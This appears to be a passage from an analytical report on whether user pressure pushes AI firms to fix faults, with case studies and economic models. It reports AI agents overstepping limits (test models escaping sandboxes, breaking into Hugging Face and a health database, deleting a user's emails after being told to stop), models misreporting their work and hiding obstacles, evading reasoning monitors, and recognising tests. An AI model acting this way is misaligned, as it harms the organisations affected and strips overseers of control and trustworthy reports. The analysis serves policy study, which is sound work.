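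Vergnolle points out that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU had assessed Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She also cites internal documents reportedly showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A firm that feared its customers' reaction to a scandal would presumably have prepared better, so this case shows little sign of the market pressure that is supposed to make firms careful before release.

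The scandal did lead the EU to ban AI systems that create sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help more than vigorous enforcement of the existing ones. The Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to protect people from such systems, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. Its questions covered the two app stores that had kept Grok available in January.

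## AI agents in 2026: incidents, user numbers and withheld releases

People who run an AI agent have agreed to use it, unlike the people in Grok's pictures. When an agent goes wrong, its users are often the first to lose something, such as their emails or passwords. If users punish any AI products for being unpredictable, agents should be among them.

### OpenClaw and its failures

OpenClaw attracted more attention than any other AI agent in early 2026. It is a free program that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It can read email, browse the web and run commands on the computer at any hour. According to Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), a Russian chronology of OpenClaw's security problems, the program relies on a separate AI model to make decisions, by default Anthropic's Claude Opus. The developer Peter Steinberger launched it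 in November 2025. He said he built it in a few weeks, using AI to write the code, with little testing or thought for security.

OpenClaw spread fast anyway. Users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, can star a project, much like bookmarking it. OpenClaw collected over 85,000 stars in about a week, according to the security company Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). By August 26 it had about 388,000, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

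In February, the OpenClaw agent of Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, began deleting her emails and continued after she told it to stop. TechBullion's *OpenClaw Has 230,000 GitHub Stars and a Security Problem* reports that she had lost weeks of correspondence by the time she shut it down. Within a week, Meta banned OpenClaw from work devices and warned staff that they could lose their jobs for installing it. TechBullion's article also promotes a paid service for running OpenClaw, so its more alarming figures call for some caution.

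Jamieson O'Reilly, of the security firm Dvuln, examined several dozen copies of OpenClaw that were reachable over the internet and found eight with no protection. Xakep explains that OpenClaw trusted any connection that seemed to come from the owner's computer, and on badly configured machines this included every connection from the internet. A stranger could read the owner's conversations, run commands and steal passwords, perhaps without the owner noticing. Researchers later found more than 30,000 copies online that did not require a password, according to TechBullion.

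Many owners also installed add-ons called skills, written by other people. An audit of OpenClaw's public directory found 824 malicious skills, about 20% of the total, although the popular skills may have been safer. Some of the malicious skills stole passwords. A few added the agent to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that criminals often use to attack other people. The owners of these machines might not notice.

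### What OpenClaw's users did next

At the beginning of February, Geo News' *Is OpenClaw, AI agent formerly known as Clawdbot, safe to use?* (2026) reported Steinberger's admission that "There is no 'perfectly secure' setup", so users had fair warning. The number of stars later rose to more than four times its late-January level. But giving a star takes almost no effort, and few people remove theirs when they delete a program. Stars can therefore show growing enthusiasm, but they are almost useless for showing whether people have stopped using the program.

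Some users probably left OpenClaw. ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026) summarises an article by a pseudonymous author, who writes that developers created smaller alternatives such as NanoClaw, while OpenAI, Microsoft and Tencent built similar agents into their own products. The author blames OpenClaw's decline on security flaws, updates that broke people's setups, and high monthly bills for the AI model, often for tasks that a simple script could have done. The article is weak evidence that many users left, and even weaker evidence of which problem made them leave.

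If the account is right, people stopped using OpenClaw but kept using agents. Some alternatives are safer because they isolate the agent from the rest of the computer, so competition may have reduced the risk to some users even though OpenClaw's problems continued.

OpenClaw's developers focused on making it easier to use. Version 2.0, released at the end of August, has a sandbox (an isolated space for running untrusted code), but it is off by default. This version also stores passwords and other secrets unencrypted, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. The pseudonymous author describes version 2.0 more favorably, as a move to strict isolation. If The Register is right about the default setting, the people who most need the sandbox are the least likely to have it on, because many of OpenClaw's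 newer users were following YouTube tutorials and may never have looked at the security settings. In November, Perry's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (2026) still described OpenClaw as a major security challenge, though a very useful program.

The fourth of the five steps hardly applies to a free program. When a user deletes OpenClaw, its developers lose no income, although the company that supplies the AI model may lose some fees. The program's flaws also did not stop OpenAI from hiring Steinberger in February, when security researchers had already published many of them.

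AutoGPT, an earlier agent, did lose its users quickly. *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, recalls that it was very popular in certain circles for a few weeks in 2023. It got stuck in loops, made things up and ran up bills, and most people had forgotten it by the end of the year. Marcus had warned the US Senate about its security risks in May 2023, but he attributes its failure to users losing patience with a program that didn't work.

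Two programs are weak evidence, but the comparison suggests that people abandon agents that fail at their tasks more readily than agents that are useful but insecure. This complicates the claim that market pressure will grow as AI improves, because a more reliable agent lacks the everyday failures that drove people away from AutoGPT but may still have security holes.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

Users of a commercial chatbot can hurt the company behind it, and some tried to in early 2026. On February 27, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon that effectively replaced Anthropic's AI with ChatGPT in classified settings (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

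The next day, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from Friday, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower (2026). From February 28 to March 3, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days, which added about eight ordinary days' worth of uninstalls in four days.

Downloads of ChatGPT also fell, by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, or about 17% in all, according to Republic World (2026). Downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, roughly doubling in two days, and Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store increased by 775% on the Saturday.

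These percentages don't show how many people left, because they depend on how many delete the app in an ordinary week. If one in a thousand American users normally deleted ChatGPT each day, the extra uninstalls would have been 0.8% of its American users. ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*. Uninstalls are also a poor guide to lost income, because deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription.

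The surge in uninstalls lasted at least four days, and uninstalls on March 3 were still 8% higher than the day before. How long people stayed away is less clear. By September, ChatGPT's website had about 5.9 billion visits a month, up from 5.7 billion in January, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026). Returning boycotters, new users or heavier use by those who stayed had therefore made up for any visits lost in March.

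ChatGPT's share of visits fell, but probably mostly for other reasons. The table compares shares of visits to chatbot websites with an estimate by the marketing agency Graphite that includes mobile apps. Graphite's estimate comes from the Russian-language article *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). Both sets of figures use Similarweb data.

| Chatbot | Website visits, October 2025 | Website visits, September 2026 | Website and app visits, July–September 2026 |
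|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 71.8% | 56.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini (Google) | 13.6% | 25.0% | 5% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2.3% | 9.6% | 6.8% |

Gemini's share of website visits rose by 11.4 percentage points, more than Claude's 7.3, although Anthropic was the company that had refused the Pentagon. Infobae attributes much of Gemini's growth to a new model and to Google's ability to promote it through its other products. Claude also had the advantage of a Super Bowl advertisement in February, which promoted it as a chatbot without ads just as ChatGPT began showing them to people who didn't pay.

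The figures that include apps look so different because people mostly use ChatGPT in the app. A count that leaves out apps will exaggerate ChatGPT's losses if its rivals' users are more likely to use a browser. In June, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported an even lower share, when ChatGPT had over a billion monthly users. Whether there appears to be evidence of a lasting boycott depends on the measure.

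The boycott shows that the third step can hold for chatbots, since someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude loses mainly saved conversations and familiar habits. The boycotters could also switch to a rival that had publicly made the opposite choice, while Grok's critics had no such rival. At least some boycotters were probably acting out of concern for other people, since few can have expected to face an autonomous weapon themselves. So users will sometimes punish a company for harming others, if the harm is prominent enough and leaving is easy.

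But they were objecting on principle to a publicly reported decision by OpenAI, not reacting to an unpredictable system, since ChatGPT answered their questions just as well on the Saturday as it had on the Friday.

### Unauthorised actions by agents in testing

If the market argument is right, a company whose agents do things nobody asked them to do should have more trouble. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported incidents in which test versions of their AI accessed other organisations' systems, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

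The most serious incidents began in July, when OpenAI models escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that another OpenAI model accessed the database of Australia's health system. OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

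OpenAI said it also paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting a big one on August 28. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to reach a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models until October 1, when it resumed with internet access blocked.

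On October 22, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported several more vulnerabilities from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, The Straits Times reported.

Customers could have discovered very little of this themselves. They learned about it because the companies, their victims or outside reviewers made it public. If customers punished a company for such reports, they would also give it a reason to publish fewer.

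### ChatGPT's audience after the incidents

There is no sign that users punished OpenAI. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by early November, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises an interview with Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) puts ChatGPT's website and app sessions at a record 61.35 billion in September. Investors also remained keen, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

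Most of the incidents happened while companies were training or testing models, and they harmed organisations such as Hugging Face. A woman who uses ChatGPT to plan meals could read about all of them and reasonably decide that they didn't affect her. Many other users presumably never heard of them. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that users don't care what agents do.

During this period, OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. It came out on September 3, first for selected organisations and then for paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The whole market was growing too, with sessions across the six chatbots that Graphite tracked 37% higher in September than a year earlier. If the incidents had driven away 20 million ChatGPT users while the new model and market growth brought in 220 million,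 OpenAI would have reported the same gain of 200 million.

A fair test would compare people who had heard about the incidents with people who were just as likely to use ChatGPT but had not heard about them. The Australian case might allow a similar comparison. If the news about the health database received much more attention in Australia than in New Zealand, researchers could compare ChatGPT's weekly use in the two countries before and after the news. A fall in Australia alone would suggest that people had reacted to the incident.

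What people let the software do also matters. ChatGPT's weekly user total includes anyone who asks a single question, so it wouldn't fall if people kept using the chatbot but stopped trusting an agent with their bank accounts. Their caution could still hurt OpenAI, because much of the appeal of newer models is that they can do longer jobs alone.

OpenAI stated that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within what users had authorised. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. The attacks were simulated, according to Mint. Both findings could be correct, because a model can follow its instructions in most office work and still exceed them in a simulated cyberattack. Even a well-informed customer has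 no practical way to tell which result better predicts what Astra will do with her files.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to bring to ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. This may be better evidence for the market argument than any count of users, since a company that expects customers to reject an unpredictable product should hold it back.

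In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking permission, and it did not always report its actions accurately. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas. The company said GPT-6.1 was not the model involved in the September 20 incident.

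Customers would have had good reason to object to these faults. If a small business asked an agent to tidy its customer records, and the agent deleted those it considered out of date but reported that it had only corrected spellings, the owner would be furious when she found out. Some customers would find out, so the first three steps could plausibly hold, and OpenAI had good reason to expect lost business.

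But customers also wanted agents that kept working on difficult tasks, which made the problem worse. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 was less prone to what Jain called "model laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. A more persistent agent finishes more jobs, but it may also carry on when it should have stopped to ask. Jain described a trade-off, and OpenAI's customers could have punished the company for going too far in either direction. A customer knows at once when an agent gives up halfway through a spreadsheet, but may learn only months later, or never, that it has exceeded its authority.

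OpenAI had commercial reasons both to release GPT-6.1 and to wait. It was competing with Anthropic for business customers, and it shelved the model the day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome. But it was also raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a scandal would have been awkward. It has since postponed the share sale until 2027.

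Waiting also cost OpenAI fairly little, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, just as Microsoft could sell its new computers while it repaired Recall. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned launch, depending on which day in October it had intended.

Concern about legal liability or regulation is another plausible reason for shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI had already told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, and it might expect claims from some of them, as well as from customers if an agent destroyed their data. Cruise had stopped carrying passengers only after a state agency suspended its permits, and an AI company facing growing scrutiny might prefer to act before regulators do. Neither Rai nor Mint mentions a lawsuit or an official order as a reason, but lawyers can influence a company's decision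 without anyone announcing it.

OpenAI's own rules have the most direct support as the explanation, because Jain said the model fell short of the company's standard. The Free Press Journal reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name. After GPT-4o's sycophantic update in 2025, OpenAI had also promised to block launches over problems with a model's behavior. Someone who believes, as LeCun and Shah do, that developers correct the problems they find could fairly cite this case.

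However, an internal standard may itself be a response to market pressure. A company may write one because its staff care about safety, because it fears lawsuits, or because it has learned that customers leave when products misbehave, and OpenAI's decision would look the same in each case. Jain also said that the company keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A company worried about customers would do that, but so would one that was simply cautious, since a released model can reach a billion people.

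OpenAI's earlier treatment of GPT-6 Astra is harder to explain by customer demand. The company slowed the model's release to add safety tests after finding that it might be able to discover and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems. It then limited the most powerful of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers, Axios reported. Some customers would have paid for these abilities, and the people at risk were mostly not its customers. OpenAI more likely acted because of its own policy and its fear of what courts or governments would do after a serious attack. It may have shelved GPT-6.1 for similar reasons.

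### The model that OpenAI released instead

If OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 to give its customers a safer model, GPT-6.2 should be better in the areas Jain mentioned. The evidence is mixed. The AI commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card, which describes the new models' abilities and risks. According to the card, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model does what people intend, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

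Failing to mention an obstacle is similar to one of the faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1. For example, an agent might report that it has moved all of a customer's files to a new system without mentioning that it skipped the 40 it could not open. The system card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, but not with GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 could therefore be much better than GPT-6.1 and still report its work less fully than GPT-6 Astra did.

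The system card also describes two faults that customers are very unlikely to notice. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. thezvi argues that similar scores on safety tests are less reassuring if models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and released the model.

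OpenAI held back a model that overstepped its instructions and released one that was better at evading monitors. Market pressure would produce roughly this pattern, because customers would often discover the first problem but would not discover the second. But OpenAI may have judged the second problem less dangerous or easier to contain, and two decisions are too few to establish a pattern. Only its internal records could show whether anyone estimated the sales it would lose by releasing either model.

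OpenAI's sales pitch for the new model hardly mentions the withheld model's faults. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with the quality of professional work and lower costs, and covers safety and alignment near the end, just before the prices. The company does claim that documents made with GPT-6.2 follow the user's directions more closely, according to Bloomberg. Customers can check that claim by reading the document, but they would find it much harder to check what an agent did to produce it.

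## When pressure from users leads to safer designs and when it does not

Users are more likely to punish a firm for faults they can see than for hidden ones, which explains much of what happened with AI agents and the other products. The table shows how far each of the five steps held in each case.

| Case | Users notice | They mind | They can leave | Their response costs more than a repair | The firm repairs the fault |
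|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall's insecure database | Only through researchers | Yes | Untested | Untested | Yes |
| Humane's AI Pin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No, it withdrew the product |
| Cruise's collision | Only through an investigation | Yes | Passengers could, pedestrians could not | Only because regulators acted | Partly |
| YouTube's weak controls | Partly | Some do | With difficulty | No sign of it | Partly |
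| Facebook, Instagram and TikTok feeds | Partly | Some do | With difficulty | No sign of it | Partly, under legal pressure |
| GPT-4o's extreme flattery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Milder flattery by chatbots | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | No sign of it | Unclear |
| Grok's sexualised images | Victims did, most users did not | Victims did, most users did not | Yes, but this did not protect victims | No sign of it | Partly, under pressure from regulators |
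| OpenClaw's security holes | Partly | Some do | Yes | No, the program is free | Partly |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's unauthorised actions | Only the company's testers did | Probably would have | Probably | Unknown | Partly, by withholding the model |

Users did not clearly bring about all five steps by themselves in any of these cases. They came closest with the AI Pin and GPT-4o's extreme flattery. Both products had faults that showed up quickly in ordinary use, and their customers had alternatives. When a fault was hidden, somebody with more time, skill or access than an ordinary user had to find it first.

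Some faults persisted because they appealed to users. People spend longer on a compulsive feed and rate a flattering chatbot more highly, and some of Grok's users wanted the images it made. A firm guided by its customers' behavior then has a reason to keep the fault.

How easily a company could fix its product also mattered. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, and Microsoft could keep selling computers while it rebuilt Recall. But an easy fix isn't always enough. YouTube could make its more effective buttons easier to find with little effort, but its viewers have given it little reason to do so.

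These are well-known cases, not a random sample. The table cannot include undiscovered faults, so it probably overstates users' power. But it also leaves out faults that firms quietly fixed before release because they feared their customers' reaction.

### Repairing a fault, ignoring it or hiding it

An invented example shows how the steps combine. Suppose a product produces 100,000 faults a year, each affecting a different user, and each customer is worth $200 to the firm. The firm's loss is:

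lost income = faults × share noticed × share of those users who leave × value of a customer

If users notice 20% of the faults and 10% of the users who notice leave, the firm would lose 2,000 customers, or $400,000. A repair costs $5 million, so the firm skips it. If users notice 90% of the faults and 60% of those who notice leave, the firm would lose $10.8 million, so it makes the repair.

| Share noticed | Share of those users who leave | Income lost in a year | Cheaper choice that year |
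|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | $0.4 million | Ignore the fault |
| 20% | 100% | $4 million | Ignore the fault |
| 90% | 10% | $1.8 million | Ignore the fault |
| 90% | 60% | $10.8 million | Repair it |

The two middle rows show why strengthening a single step may achieve nothing. The firm ignores the fault when only 20% of users notice it, even if all of them leave, and when nearly everyone notices it but only 10% of them leave. The repair pays for itself within a year only if the share of users who notice the fault, multiplied by the share of those who then leave, exceeds 25%.

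The firm may have a third option, which is to make the fault harder to notice. Suppose it can do this for $1 million, for example by having an agent report a failed task as finished. If the share of failures that users notice falls from 90% to 10%, the firm's loss from departing customers falls from $10.8 million to $1.2 million. Hiding the fault therefore costs $2.2 million in total and saves the firm $8.6 million, compared with $5.8 million for the repair. The firm hides the fault, and all 100,000 failures still happen.

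A more patient firm might choose differently. If the repair and the concealment are each paid for only once, hiding the fault costs $1 million at the start plus $1.2 million a year in lost customers, which exceeds the $5 million cost of the repair after about three years and four months. A fault that loses the firm $1.8 million a year is worth repairing if the firm expects to sell the product for at least three years. But many AI companies replace a model within months, and a firm that is running out of money may not plan that far ahead.

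Real firms also don't know these numbers. They see customers leaving but often can't tell why, and they may underestimate how many more would leave if the concealment became public.

### What consumers know and who gets hurt

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, examined whether AI companies have enough reason to make their products safe. They accepted that market forces can reward safety if the company and its customers both have accurate information about the product's risks, and if customers prefer safer products and act on that preference. Customers will then avoid a dangerous product or pay less for it, and a company that expects to deal with them for years will protect its reputation.

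They doubted that customers of advanced AI would have this information. Airline passengers cannot evaluate the software that helps fly the plane, and buyers of complex machine learning models face a similar difficulty. If buyers cannot tell a risky system from a safe one, they will not pay more for the safe one and cannot single out companies that spend too little on safety.

The company may not know about a product's faults either. Neural networks are hard to interpret, and developers usually cannot test every possible input. An overconfident company may therefore release a dangerous product even though it is afraid of losing customers. This is a problem for the market argument even where all five steps would hold, because a company cannot fix a fault it doesn't know about before release.

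Askell and colleagues also expected much of the harm to fall on third parties. One of their examples is software that assesses the risk posed by people awaiting trial. The customer is a court or another public body, but a biased assessment mainly harms the accused. Other harms have no obvious victim who could complain. If AI makes people trust online sources less, for example, the damage spreads across society and may come from many companies' products. Some of the harm may also fall on future generations, who cannot boycott the companies responsible.

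The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), draws on the work of over 100 experts and gives a similar account of market failure, in which companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

Each of these properties weakens a different part of the market argument. Suppose a chatbot's poor financial advice costs ten million people $5 each, or $50 million in total. Few people would spend an hour moving to another chatbot over $5. If the losses appear only ten years later, most users will have chosen their next chatbot long before they find out. And if they also took advice from a bank, a friend and a website, they may never know that the chatbot caused the loss.

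Bengio and colleagues cite non-consensual intimate imagery as an example of harm to third parties. Such imagery was a problem with Grok even though the harm was immediate and easy to trace.

They also point out that a small number of AI models support products in many industries. This weakens the third step in a way customers may not notice. Someone who leaves a bank because its chatbot gave her wrong information may join another whose chatbot uses the same model and makes the same mistake. The company that trained the model then loses no business.

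### The advantage of being first

Testing takes time and money, so a company that would lose customers over a fault may still release its product early if it would lose more by coming second. Askell and colleagues describe several possible advantages of being first. The leader may be able to patent its inventions or keep them secret, get scarce hardware and talent before its rivals, and win customers who later find it costly to switch.

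Suppose two companies are developing similar products. The first to release will earn $10 billion and the second $4 billion. If both test thoroughly, each has an even chance of being first and can expect $7 billion. A company that skips the tests will beat one that doesn't, but can expect to lose $2 billion from accidents.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | $7 billion | $4 billion |
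| Company skips the tests | $8 billion | $5 billion |

Each company earns $1 billion more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. If both skip them, neither gains a lead, and each earns $5 billion instead of the $7 billion it would earn if both tested. Both would prefer an agreement to test, but each would have a reason to break it. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. Customers also suffer, because they get two risky products.

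The result changes if accidents cost the careless company more than $3 billion, because testing then pays better whatever the rival does. This is consistent with Askell and colleagues' explanation of why drug companies, which also gain from being early, do not generally race to abandon safety. In their account, regulation, liability and market forces in more established industries together make safety failures expensive enough to discourage such a race.

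The argument depends on how much companies gain by being first, and Askell and colleagues admit that the advantage may be small or absent. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they may know more about what customers and regulators want. Askell and colleagues therefore present their analysis as covering more pessimistic scenarios. They also think it unrealistic to assume that companies care only about profit, since the people who run and work for them often care about the effects of their products.

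Bengio and colleagues see the same conflict between speed and safety in today's AI industry. A company that delays a model for more tests may lose market share to a less cautious rival. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but little evidence shows how well these work in the long term. Governments may face the same conflict, because many see AI as economically and strategically important.

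### A model in which competition increases safety

Competition can make firms spend more on safety, as it does in a mathematical model from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026). In this model, a provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. These might be travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions, and an agency could lose its good reputation if the chatbot gave bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

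The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in making the model safe.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much to invest in further safety training for its own version.
4. The firms compete for customers by deciding how much to produce.

At every stage, each company tries to maximise its profit and takes account of what will happen next. The model assumes that accidents become rarer as the companies train on more safety data, so a firm's cost for each unit it sells is:

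unit cost = *a* + *b* ÷ *n*^*β*

Here *n* is the effective amount of safety data, which combines the firm's own data with the provider's. The provider's data benefits every firm, but it counts for less in any one firm because it is less specific to that firm's work. The number *a* is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model, including the cost of any accidents that more data could not prevent. The number *b* is how much a lack of data adds to the unit cost, and *β* is how quickly this extra cost falls as data increases.

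Suppose *a* is $10, *b* is $2 and *β* is 0.5. Each sale then costs the firm $10.20 with 100 units of data, $10.10 with 400 units and $10.02 with 10,000 units. Each further reduction requires much more data, so a firm stops adding data when more would cost more than it saves.

If the provider invests more, the firms spend less of their own money, but the effective amount of data never falls as a result. With enough firms to serve, the provider may invest so much that the firms do no safety training of their own.

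### Why firms invest more and the provider may invest less

An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its costs and can sell more holidays, partly by taking customers from other agencies. Taking those customers benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole, so the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit.

Tsoy's formulas show how large this effect can be. If five firms sell moderately good substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), *β* is 1, and the firms do some of the safety training themselves, they end up with about 53% more effective safety data than would maximise industry profit.

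This doesn't mean the products are too safe. Tsoy also compares the firms' investment with the amount that would maximise "market welfare", the sum of the companies' profits and the benefits consumers get from their purchases. By this measure, the same five firms invest about 3% too little. If their products were closer substitutes, the firms could invest too much. Market welfare leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers, and including it can raise the ideal level of investment.

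Adding more firms does not necessarily help either. Each firm then sells less, so it gains less from lowering its unit cost and has less reason to invest.

The provider may not earn enough from extra safety training to cover its cost, even when the industry as a whole would gain. Suppose the training would cost the provider $6 million and save five firms $2 million each, for an overall gain of $4 million. If the provider can obtain only half of the firms' savings through higher fees, it would receive $5 million and lose $1 million, so it does not do the training.

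The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the provider a little more. In the model they don't, because each firm bargains separately and the provider has already invested by the time they agree on fees. As a result, the provider may invest too little, but not necessarily, because rivalry can make the firms willing to pay more for safety than it is worth to the industry, which pushes the provider's investment up.

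### How far the model applies

The model assumes that accidents cost firms money, through damaged reputations or regulatory penalties, which is much of what the market argument has to prove. If users are the only source of pressure and they notice one accident in a hundred, *b* may be a hundredth of what it would be if they noticed every one. With *β* equal to 1, the firms' target for safety data would then fall by 90%. If users liked the fault, as many like mild flattery, *b* could be zero or negative, and firms would have no reason to pay to fix it.

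The model also assumes that accidents do not damage the provider's reputation. This may be realistic for a company whose AI works unseen inside a travel agency's website, but less so for OpenAI, whose name is on ChatGPT.

Tsoy disagrees with Askell and colleagues about competition less than it might seem. In Tsoy's model, safety lowers a firm's costs and nobody gains by releasing a product early. In the race that Askell and colleagues describe, safety takes valuable time. Tsoy's model seems to fit travel agencies that all use an existing AI model, while the race fits companies competing to build the next one. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and covers only less serious errors that decline steadily as training data increases.

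### Independent testing

Independent testing mainly strengthens the first step. Testers can look for faults that customers would never find and publish results that let buyers compare products.

Testing can also make concealment less attractive and so strengthen the fifth step. In the earlier example, hiding the fault cost the firm $2.2 million and repairing it cost $5 million. If testers expose the fault and the share of users who notice it returns to 90%, the firm loses the full $10.8 million plus the $1 million it spent on hiding the fault. Repairing it becomes cheaper than hiding it once the chance of exposure exceeds about 29%, so testers don't have to catch every firm.

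Private regulators need a reason to test thoroughly, and the obvious way of paying them may not provide one. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a system in which governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire private regulators to check their compliance. A regulator can pay for expensive, effective tests or run cheap ones that find nothing. The companies see which it has chosen before deciding how careful to be.

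If the government pays regulators a bounty for every unsafe company they catch, a regulator whose excellent tests scare companies into behaving safely earns nothing. Regulators therefore have little reason to pay for good tests, and without those tests companies can go back to taking risks. Bova and colleagues found that it works better to pay regulators unless they miss unsafe behavior they should have detected. They accept that the government would then have to monitor the market closely itself to discover what regulators missed. They also warn that strict checks can needlessly slow down companies whose products carry little risk.

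Testers may still measure the wrong things. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice. Yet these models scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable ones. A buyer who relied on the scores could have chosen a warmer model without learning that it made more errors.

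Testing does not make people care about the results. A published score for sexualised images would have mattered little to Grok's users, although it might have helped regulators, advertisers and app stores.

### Data portability

Data portability, which lets people take their data from one service to another, strengthens the third step. Someone who has used a chatbot for two years may have hundreds of saved conversations and a long record of her preferences. If she can move them to a rival in a few minutes, she is more likely to leave over a fault that annoys her. A company that gained customers by being first would also find it harder to keep them after a competitor built something safer.

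Data portability does much less against network effects. A student could move all her photos and messages from Instagram to a new app and still find none of her friends there. She could contact them from the new app only if the two services worked together.

Portability also does nothing for people who haven't noticed the fault. In the numerical example, the firm would ignore a fault that only 20% of users noticed, even if portability led all of those users to leave. If 90% noticed, the firm would have to repair it once about 28% of them left. Portability is therefore most useful for obvious faults that people put up with because moving is a nuisance. Some who move might also choose a more flattering or habit-forming product.

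### Liability

Liability strengthens the fourth step, because a firm may have to pay for harm even if none of its customers leave. In the example with the hidden fault, ignoring it cost the firm $4.6 million less than repairing it. Damages averaging just over $46 for each of the 100,000 faults would make repair the less expensive choice. But people who never notice the harm, or cannot trace it, will not sue. If only one victim in a hundred won compensation, the average award would have to exceed $4,600 to have the same effect.

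Legal scholars disagree about whether liability adds much to market pressure. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argued that it is often not worth its cost for widely sold products such as cars and drugs. Consumers and regulators commonly notice when these products injure people, so manufacturers already have strong reasons to make them safe. Only the additional safety that liability produces should count in its favor. Polinsky and Shavell reported that liability had not measurably improved safety for the several widely sold products that researchers had studied.

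Polinsky and Shavell also considered the other benefits of product liability. It compensates victims, but insurance often covers some or all of their losses. It also raises the prices of dangerous products, which can make consumers more aware of risks they underestimate, but it may raise them too much. Against these benefits, they weighed the two sides' legal expenses, which together average more than a dollar for every dollar that victims receive. They wanted more scepticism about product liability, but did not call for an immediate change in the law.

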